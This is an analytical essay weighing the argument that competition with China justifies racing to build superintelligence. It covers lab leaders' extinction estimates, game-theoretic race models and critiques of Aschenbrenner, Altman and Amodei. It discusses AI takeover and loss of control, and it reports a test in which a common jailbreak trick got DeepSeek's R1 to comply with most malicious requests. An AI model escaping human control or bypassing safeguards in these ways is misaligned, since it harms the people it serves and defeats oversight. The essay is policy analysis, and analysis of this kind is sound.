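# Does competition with China justify racing to build AI that might cause extinction?

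## What the China argument claims and what it has to prove

The China argument is the claim that American labs must keep building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) quickly because otherwise China will build it first. Its best-known advocates run frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published versions of it in 2024. By late 2026 Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down, though he opposed a pause that left China out.

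Both men have also warned that the technology might end humanity. In 2023 they signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories' companies kept building the technology. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes leaders who acknowledge a possible catastrophe while they race to make the technology more powerful. Competition with China is one explanation for why they continue.

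The danger comes partly from what people might do with AI, such as designing biological weapons, and partly from the systems themselves. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the nightmare case as AI improving AI faster than people can understand or contain the process.

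### The probabilities the leaders have stated

On 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, and put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios was still citing that figure a year after the interview. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports Amodei's range as 10% to 25%.

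Sam Altman has avoided putting a number on the risk of extinction. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*, reprints an older remark of his that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be some great companies in the meantime. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 he called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" and declined to give even a range. Six weeks later, Fortune magazine asked him about a 10% chance of extinction. He replied that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, but that companies and governments should treat the risk as intolerable. The News International's *OpenAI's Sam Altman rules out IPO this year* (2026) quotes him as saying that everyone involved had a tremendous responsibility, "whether it's 10 or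 eight or six".

Fortune asked its question after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and publicly accused them of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task.

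Estimates outside the two companies range much more widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports both the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% and the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, objects that both the percentages and the periods they cover look arbitrary. The figures also refer to different events. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, while Amodei's is for any very bad outcome, with no deadline.

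The total risk matters less to the China argument than how much of it comes from racing. If the risk were 25% at any speed, racing would not add to it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is unusual in having put a number on the risk of moving fast. In a November 2026 lecture he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, also quotes him as saying that the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Without a matching figure for slower development, we can only guess how much risk racing adds.

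### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Superintelligence is coming soon.
2. Whoever has it first gains decisive power.
3. China will build it if American labs slow down.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk that American speed adds.
5. Nobody can verify an agreement to slow down together.

The urgency of the China argument depends on timing. If superintelligence were decades away, the United States could lose a year now and make it up later. Amodei expects something close to it within a few years, which he describes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* as "a country of geniuses in a data center". Many in the industry think we already have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold that means an AI can do most intellectual work as well as people. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI,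 welcomed the public to the "AGI era" when the company released its Astra model in September 2026. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called disputes over the exact definition a distraction from how capable the models had become. But the China argument is about superintelligence, and a system that matches people at most work does not by itself give its owner decisive power.

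Donald Trump gave the shortest version of the premise about power in September 2026: "whoever wins AI wins." The lead here means the number of months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. A lead of a few months is decisive only if the leader can turn it into a lasting advantage before the follower catches up. The usual explanation of how it could do so is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that a small gap grows into a large one. This is also the process that the leaders' own researchers fear most. Christiano expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment. If that happened, the country that finished first would hold no power either. Anyone who argues that self-improvement makes winning valuable therefore has to explain how the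 winner would stay in control.

Whether China would build superintelligence if American labs slowed down depends partly on whether Chinese developers have the will and enough compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, are meant to keep compute from them. The length of the slowdown matters too, since American labs would still finish first if the delay were shorter than their lead. And to the extent that Chinese labs learn from American models, an American slowdown would slow them as well. Amodei has written that not building the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". That may be true if American labs gave up altogether, but it does not follow that a six-month delay would have the same result.

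The fourth premise compares political harm with added physical danger. People who accept it usually have in mind an authoritarian state with a permanent advantage over every other country, which could be very bad. But this would be less final than extinction, because the population might one day recover. The comparison also depends on how careful a Chinese developer would be, because a reckless winner in Beijing could kill Americans as easily as one in California.

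Verification gives each party to an agreement a way to check that the others are keeping it. The fifth premise claims more than that no such agreement exists today, because it rules out a remedy that would otherwise be better than racing. Altman seems not to accept the premise fully, since Fortune reports that he believes the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules even as they compete for leadership. Some possible agreements are purely domestic. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports that Altman suggested a coordinated plan among the companies might come soon. Such a plan could include pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

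If all five premises are true, they support the conclusion that the United States should lead. A company that cites them to defend its own conduct must also show that it should race, which could be false even if every premise is true. If one of several American frontier labs stopped, the others might keep the national lead intact. Rivalry among American labs may also push all of them to move faster than staying ahead of China requires. A lab can reply that it is more careful than its American competitors and that its presence makes the frontier safer. That may be a good reason to stay in business, but it is an argument about competitors such as OpenAI or Google, not about China.

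### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises trade off against one another. Suppose survival under democratic leadership is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and survival under Chinese leadership is worth *w*, which each reader has to choose. Racing carries a 25% risk of extinction and a 10% chance that China is first. If the United States slows alone, the extinction risk falls to 15% but China's chance of being first rises to 30%. If both countries slow, the extinction risk also falls to 15%, but China's chance stays at 10%. The value of each option is the probability of survival multiplied by the average worth of the world that survives.

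| Option | Value | If *w* = 0.2 | If *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.75(0.9 + 0.1*w*) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Slowing alone | 0.85(0.7 + 0.3*w*) | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Slowing jointly | 0.85(0.9 + 0.1*w*) | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Racing is better than slowing down alone only if *w* is below about 0.44, meaning that you value survival under Chinese leadership less than 44% as much as survival under democratic leadership. The formula for slowing alone assumes that a Chinese winner would be as careful as an American winner that had slowed down. If a Chinese winner would run a 25% risk, slowing alone is worth 0.595 + 0.225*w* and the threshold rises to about 0.53, which makes racing easier to defend.

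Other changes matter more. If racing carried a 20% risk of extinction instead of 25%, the threshold would rise to about 0.71. If slowing unilaterally raised China's chance of being first to only 15%, because the American lead was large enough to absorb most of the delay, racing would be the worse choice at every value of *w* from 0 to 1. Two people with the same opinion of the Chinese government can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about the size of the lead or how much danger racing adds.

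A joint slowdown is better than racing whatever *w* is, and better than slowing alone for anyone who prefers democratic leadership at all. Much therefore depends on whether the two countries can agree to one. Suppose the United States tries for an agreement and, if it fails, ends up having slowed alone. With *w* at 0.2, trying is better than racing if the chance of success is above about one in three. Even for someone who considers Chinese leadership as bad as extinction (*w* = 0), a 47% chance is enough. Good verification would lower these thresholds, because a country that catches cheating early can speed up again before it has lost much ground.

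### Racing to the Precipice

The example treats the risk of each option as fixed. In a real race, the risk depends on how the competitors respond to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this process mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

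A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the worked example's terms, *e* is 1 − *w*.

When *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning in place of a successful rival is worth *s* times *e*. But the team also runs the extra risk in the one case out of *n* in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if that figure exceeds 1, teams choose total safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its choice alone. Teams can reach it gradually, as each cuts a little safety in response to the others.

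With *µ* set to 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between the teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually does too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions.

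When everyone can see everyone's capabilities, the leading team's safety equals its margin over the runner-up divided by enmity (how bad each team thinks the other's victory would be), up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. This partly supports people who want a large American lead, because a wide margin leaves room for precautions. But it is also a problem for the China argument, because the worse each side thinks the other's victory would be, the more reason it has to race and the less safety the winner will have kept.

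The model assumes identical teams in a single winner-take-all contest, so its percentages are not forecasts for OpenAI or China. Armstrong and colleagues use it to find what might reduce the danger. They suggest building trust between nations, sharing technology, merging projects and making agreements that let the teams leave the equilibrium. They also argue that secrecy about capabilities can make a race safer but makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

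The number of teams also matters for how companies act. China and the United States look like two competitors, but each American frontier lab makes its own choice about safety and so counts as a separate team. A lab that enters the race to keep America ahead still adds a competitor. With full enmity, no information and *µ* at 1, a third team raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%. The model assumes the same enmity between every pair of rivals, though American labs may mind losing to each other less than losing to China.

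## 2024: Altman, Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue for staying ahead

Between June and October 2024, three people who ran or had worked at American frontier labs published full versions of the China argument. All three wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead, but they treated the danger of AI itself differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that America could slow down later without falling behind. Sam Altman did not discuss extinction, and Dario Amodei deliberately set it aside.

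### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputed the charge, saying he had only shared a largely harmless document with three outside researchers, according to The Decoder. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays arguing that AGI might arrive by 2027 and that the United States must reach superintelligence before China.

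Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in AI could give a country decisive military power, because billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the effect to the Gulf War, when a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years fought Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles. If AI improved itself fast enough, he thinks a lead of months might suffice. The Gulf War shows that a technological lead of decades can be decisive, but it is much less certain that a year's lead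 in AI would produce one that large, since someone still has to build and test the weapons.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese models were at best equal to those of second-tier American labs, but he expected China to catch up by building more data centres and stealing American technology. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version gave a half to a third of the performance per dollar. He thought China could absorb the extra cost because making the chips is a small part of the price of a data centre. Electricity would be the tighter limit, but in ten years China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. American labs had better algorithms, which he thought might soon be worth as much as a 10 or even 100 times larger computing cluster. But the labs' security was so poor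 that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms or copy a finished model.

If Aschenbrenner was right about theft, speed alone would not have preserved the lead, because every American advance would also have helped China. His most urgent demand was that the labs be locked down before they leaked key breakthroughs, which he expected to happen within 12 to 24 months.

He also took the danger of catastrophe seriously. He thought the greatest existential risk was that AI would help people invent new means of mass death, such as bioweapons cheap enough for terrorists. He expected severe alignment problems as well, and thought that solving them might require a six-month delay at a critical moment. The length of the lead therefore mattered greatly to him. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would fall four months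 behind, so he expected it not to stop. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches a similar result. But a company whose closest American competitor is a few weeks behind may feel unable to pause, however far behind China is.

Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful" because a country could gain too much by cheating. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI can be decisive, a country that secretly restarts its programme could win outright. He proposed that, once it was clear America would win, the United States should offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI and promise not to interfere in China's affairs if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

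One problem with this offer is that China would receive it just as it realised it was losing, when it would have most reason to attack American data centres. Aschenbrenner hoped the offer would prevent such an attack, but acknowledged that the incentives to strike first would be tremendous. China would also have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country it could no longer deter.

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund in 2024, also called Situational Awareness, to invest in the growth of AI. By October 2025 it had $1.5 billion, according to Goldman's profile of him in Fortune (2025), which also describes his influence in Washington. The fund peaked at $45 billion and then lost roughly $35 billion in two weeks in late July 2026, The Free Press reported. It also sold its stake in Anthropic hurriedly, at a 20% discount (Dina, 2026). The fund gave Aschenbrenner a financial interest in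 rapid AI development, which is a reason to check his claims carefully, but its losses are not evidence for or against his views on China.

### Altman's "no third option"

Altman's op-ed *Who will control the future of AI?* appeared in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'*, summarises the choice that it presents. Either the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits around the world, or authoritarian governments use it to entrench and expand their power. "There is no third option", Altman wrote. He asked for four things:

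- stronger security, so that hackers could not steal models and training data;
- many more data centres and power plants;
- clear policies on export controls and foreign investment, including which chips and data companies could house abroad;
- new international bodies to set norms for AI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses.

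In an interview published alongside the op-ed, Altman complained that Washington was not taking AI seriously enough and urged state governments to do more to provide data centres, power, water and manufacturing. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* also quotes his hope for "the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here".

Although Altman had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier, his op-ed mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. He discusses safety mainly when he calls for international norms, and there he accepts that the United States will have to engage with China and maintain a dialogue. This fits poorly with his claim that there is "no third option", because two rivals that agree on safety rules are no longer simply racing.

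Altman expected that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would force companies to hand over user data, spy on their citizens and build new cyberweapons. These harms are serious, but far less so than the total military dominance that Aschenbrenner feared. In terms of the worked example, they suggest a fairly high *w*, which makes racing harder to justify. Altman also compared democratic AI only with authoritarian AI, so he never had to compare a fast democratic project with a slower one.

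The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, replied the same day with *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed that the country needed better cybersecurity and clear export controls, but called the safety part of the plan "vaporware". He objected that Altman had asked for investments that would benefit his own business and for no immediate regulation. A policy can benefit both a company and its country. But better security would be useful whether America raced or slowed down, unlike building data centres as fast as possible.

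### Amodei's entente strategy

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how good the future could be if everything goes right with AI. He wrote that most people underestimated both the benefits and how bad the risks could be, but he focused on the benefits. He thought "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, could come as early as 2026. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and millions of copies could work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

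He was less confident about politics than about medicine. AI would help people cure diseases, but it could help dictators with propaganda and surveillance just as easily as it helped their opponents. Amodei therefore proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, scales up AI quickly and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.
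2. With the resulting advantage, which may be only temporary, it uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority".
3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries, in exchange for their support in promoting democracy.
4. Its adversaries become so isolated that they are better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, with democracies permanently in the lead.

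China would probably find this offer less attractive than Aschenbrenner's, which included a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Amodei wanted democracies to provide information services that autocracies could not block, and he hoped that AI would help dissidents undermine repressive governments. The Chinese Communist Party might reasonably conclude that it would lose power if it accepted the benefits.

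It is also unclear how a temporary advantage would become permanent. Aschenbrenner relies on AI improving itself extremely rapidly. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than many people imagine, because experiments, construction and laws all take time. His argument therefore depends on chip restrictions holding China back for much longer, and he defended those restrictions in later essays.

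The strategy includes no point at which the coalition slows down to make its systems safe. Amodei assumes that the AI does what its developers intend, and notes that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". That assumption is reasonable in an essay about what could go right, but he also recommends "scaling quickly" in the real world, where the risk of unaligned AI is the main reason not to.

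### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, replied to Amodei the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. He called the entente strategy a delusion and the contest a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control AGI, both countries lose as soon as either builds it. Tegmark believes we are in a suicide race because we are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that most alignment work has trained models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things.

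He challenged the companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and said he would not believe any company that claimed to be keeping such a plan secret from its competitors. A company that lost the race would much rather have the winner use its plan than have uncontrolled machines take over, so it would have a strong reason to share the plan.

The race is suicidal only if loss of control is close to certain. Amodei puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, which makes a race a terrible gamble, but one that would usually benefit the winner. One reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement was whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. The reader guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody intervened. If so, Amodei would have a strong reason to race even though he takes the risk of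 disaster seriously.

Tegmark would rather see countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, by which he means systems that people can control and use for specific goals. AGI developers would have to wait until they could offer quantitative safety guarantees, just as jet engine makers have to quantify their engines' failure rate. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, for the same selfish reasons that they regulate drugs and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues took up the idea that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

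The comparison with drugs is limited because an unsafe medicine mainly harms people in the country that approves it, while strict American AI standards would not protect Americans from a careless Chinese project.

Another reader asked Tegmark whether compelling evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as quickly as possible, and had worse safety plans than the Americans, would persuade him to support the entente strategy. The reader saw only two options in that case, getting there first or hoping that China changed course. Tegmark replied that neither country needs an agreement to hold back. He said the Communist Party has no interest in letting a Chinese company build something that would take away its power, but he thought leaders on both sides had not understood this yet.

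That is a reason to think the scenario unlikely, but it does not settle what America should do if it happens. If control is as hopeless as Tegmark thinks, America should not race even in that scenario, because a second racer would only bring the disaster sooner. If control is merely difficult, a careful American project could be better than a reckless Chinese one.

### Hanania: announcing a race may start one

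The political commentator Richard Hanania replied to Aschenbrenner from a different direction. He accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence would arrive by about 2027 and bring military power. What to do then depends on whether China takes AI seriously and whether researchers can solve alignment while moving fast:

| | Alignment is solvable at speed | Alignment is not solvable at speed |
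|---|---|---|
| **China does not focus on AI** | America has little reason to slow down | America can slow down alone |
| **China focuses on AI** | America should secure its labs and race, as Aschenbrenner argues | America should seek an agreement; if that fails, even the winner may be doomed |

In both columns, China's attention makes matters worse, and Hanania feared that warnings about a race would attract it. He argued that Chinese leaders are very open to Western ideas, from communism to the fears of overpopulation behind the one-child policy. His main comparison was with biotechnology, where some Americans had predicted that China would pursue genetic enhancement without moral qualms. But when He Jiankui created the first gene-edited baby, Western ethicists protested and China sent him to prison for three years. Hanania thought that Chinese officials often copy their peers abroad instead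 of calculating what would make their country powerful, so if Washington treats AI as a weapon, Beijing will learn to do the same. He recommended improving security at the labs quietly, and he was more optimistic than most about reaching an agreement with China.

Aschenbrenner had admitted on a podcast that this was a difficult trade-off, and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him. Hanania relies on one scientist's prison sentence, which is weak evidence of how a government would treat a technology with obvious military uses. Officials who copy their peers might have copied America's AI boom even if they had heard nothing about national security. Hanania's advice also only works until China takes notice. But if American warnings did help to start a race, the people who gave them cannot treat Chinese competition as something that would have happened anyway.

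### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, argue against racing from premises its supporters accept. They grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They then argue that a country with these beliefs should expect three dangers from racing.

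One risk is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. America could avoid this if China did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race. America could try to keep the project secret, but the enormous data centres it needed would be hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Good security would not remove the danger either, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not steal the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

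Another danger is that developers lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage requires AI to improve too fast for anyone else to keep up, which is when developers would have the least time to find new methods of control. Losing control would also be most dangerous if the AI could defeat any army.

The remaining danger is that whoever controlled a superintelligence that could overpower China could also overpower the rest of the United States. A small group of officials or executives would then hold the kind of unchecked power that the race was supposed to prevent China from gaining.

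Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate this with invented payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the other country holds back with probability *p*, holding back has an expected payoff of 10*p* and racing has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With payoffs like these, even quite unreliable verification would be enough to make holding back the better choice.

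A defender of racing can dispute the payoff of 2 for the country that races alone. If winning were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff low partly because they assume that governments want to survive, not to dominate. Someone who hopes for Amodei's "eternal 1991" wants more than survival, so they may value victory much more.

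They also give an example that supports the other side's case for racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Without an agreement, the United States will build it if it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. An agreement would reverse that decision only if it cut the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%.

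A defender can also argue that a country might gain a decisive advantage gradually. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would see this coming and could attack or spy, and that gradual advances tend to spread across borders. Export controls are meant to prevent that spread, so the reply is weaker against Amodei than against Aschenbrenner. But slower progress makes the race less urgent, because a country that delays for a few months is less likely to lose.

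Katzke and Futerman's case for verification is weaker. They explain that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a military technology from its civilian uses and the wider economy does not depend on it. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because satellites could see its data centres and nobody would yet be using its product. But the companies trying to build superintelligence sell each generation of their models to ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to tell the last permitted model from the first forbidden one, probably in the same buildings. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

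Their conclusion applies only to a race for superintelligence. They argue that the United States can keep a general technological advantage over China without joining that race. A government could therefore accept their argument and still restrict chip exports, but a company that accepted it could not cite China as a reason to build superintelligence quickly.

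## From DeepSeek to mid-2026: chip controls, China's progress and the charge of rationalization

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning and had apparently cost far less to build. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Export controls looked like a failure, because a Chinese lab had come this close with limited access to American chips. Amodei replied within days that DeepSeek had made the controls more important. Over the next 18 months they became the centre of his case, because he thought they could give democracies a lead and some time to be careful.

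### Amodei's case for export controls

The United States does not let companies sell China the best AI chips, and it works with allies to restrict the machines that make them. The Biden administration introduced broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, when it banned the H800, a chip the first rules had allowed. China has trouble replacing these chips because it cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

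Amodei estimated in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He thought its low cost was less surprising than it looked. The widely quoted $6 million covered a single training run, while DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. The cost of training a model of a given ability was also falling about fourfold a year. Companies had responded to earlier savings by training smarter models instead of buying fewer chips, and he expected this to continue until AI surpassed almost all humans at almost everything. He thought that would take millions of chips and probably happen in 2026 or 2027.

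If China could get millions of chips, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world in which both countries had powerful AI. He feared that China would then pull ahead even if its models were no better, because it could direct more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China could not get the chips, he expected a "unipolar" world, at least for a while, in which America and its allies might use AI to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. His entente strategy of 2024 had not explained how a temporary lead would last. The new explanation relied on recursive self-improvement, the process that makes losing control most likely.

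A year later, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) discussed that danger at length. He considered it a real risk, though not an inevitable or even probable one, and acknowledged that taking time to build AI safely conflicted with staying ahead of authoritarian countries. But he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce an agreement.

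Amodei's solution was to slow China first. If democracies denied China chips and chip-making equipment, he argued, they would have time to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. Aschenbrenner had wanted a long lead for the same reason. Amodei thought the controls could delay China for a few years at most, because it would eventually make its own chips.

Amodei also wrote in the essay that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". This claim weakens the China argument as a defence of any one company.

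Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, described two possible futures. In the better one, the US government stops chip smuggling and other evasion, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains more from its models because it puts them to use faster. Anthropic argued that a close race would pressure companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate.

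There was also evidence that Chinese developers were less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When testers at a US government centre used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These results support the premise that a Chinese winner would be more dangerous, but they concern misuse and are little evidence of who would better control a superintelligence.

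In the better future, however, the American lead is still growing in 2028. If the United States were using its lead to take more time for safety, the lead would shrink or at least stop growing. A wide lead over China would also do nothing to ease the rivalry among American labs.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) came closer to explaining how democracies would use the time. He proposed requiring outside tests of the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Blocking a release might delay products considerably, but the company could still train the next model and use it for its own research, unless the law treated internal use as a release. He also renewed his call for a coalition of democracies that would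 deny chips to its adversaries, and compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

### Do the controls make a race more likely?

A Chinese official who read that comparison would have good reason to want China to catch up. The main objection to the controls as a safety measure is that they gain time by threatening China, whose cooperation would gain much more. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write that a country that is racing has two main priorities, slowing down competitors and removing limits on its own developers.

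American rhetoric may already have weakened the people in China who want more caution. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by saying the United States was in a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed out that it made it very hard for advocates of safety guardrails in China to make their case, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).

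Amodei replies that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever America does. Anthropic notes that Beijing's largest chip programmes began years before the controls. That is a good answer to the claim that the controls caused China to seek independence, but it does not address the point about trust. Anthropic also argues that talks about safety are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. A country that is losing does have more reason to want everyone to slow down, but it also has more reason to suspect that an agreement would keep it permanently in second place, and the leader has less reason to offer one.

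Chip controls are easiest to defend if China would race anyway. If it would not, the controls may provoke it into racing. Even Amodei expects them to work for only a few years, so democracies that failed to use that time would then face a China that has its own chips and is less willing to negotiate.

### How large is the American lead?

Estimates of the lead vary partly because they measure different things. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and calculates how long Chinese models take to reach each level that American models have reached. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) quotes the report as saying that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

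| Source | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | DeepSeek-V3, late 2024 | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Business Today, citing Stanford | March 2026 | 2.7% difference in performance |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | At least several months |

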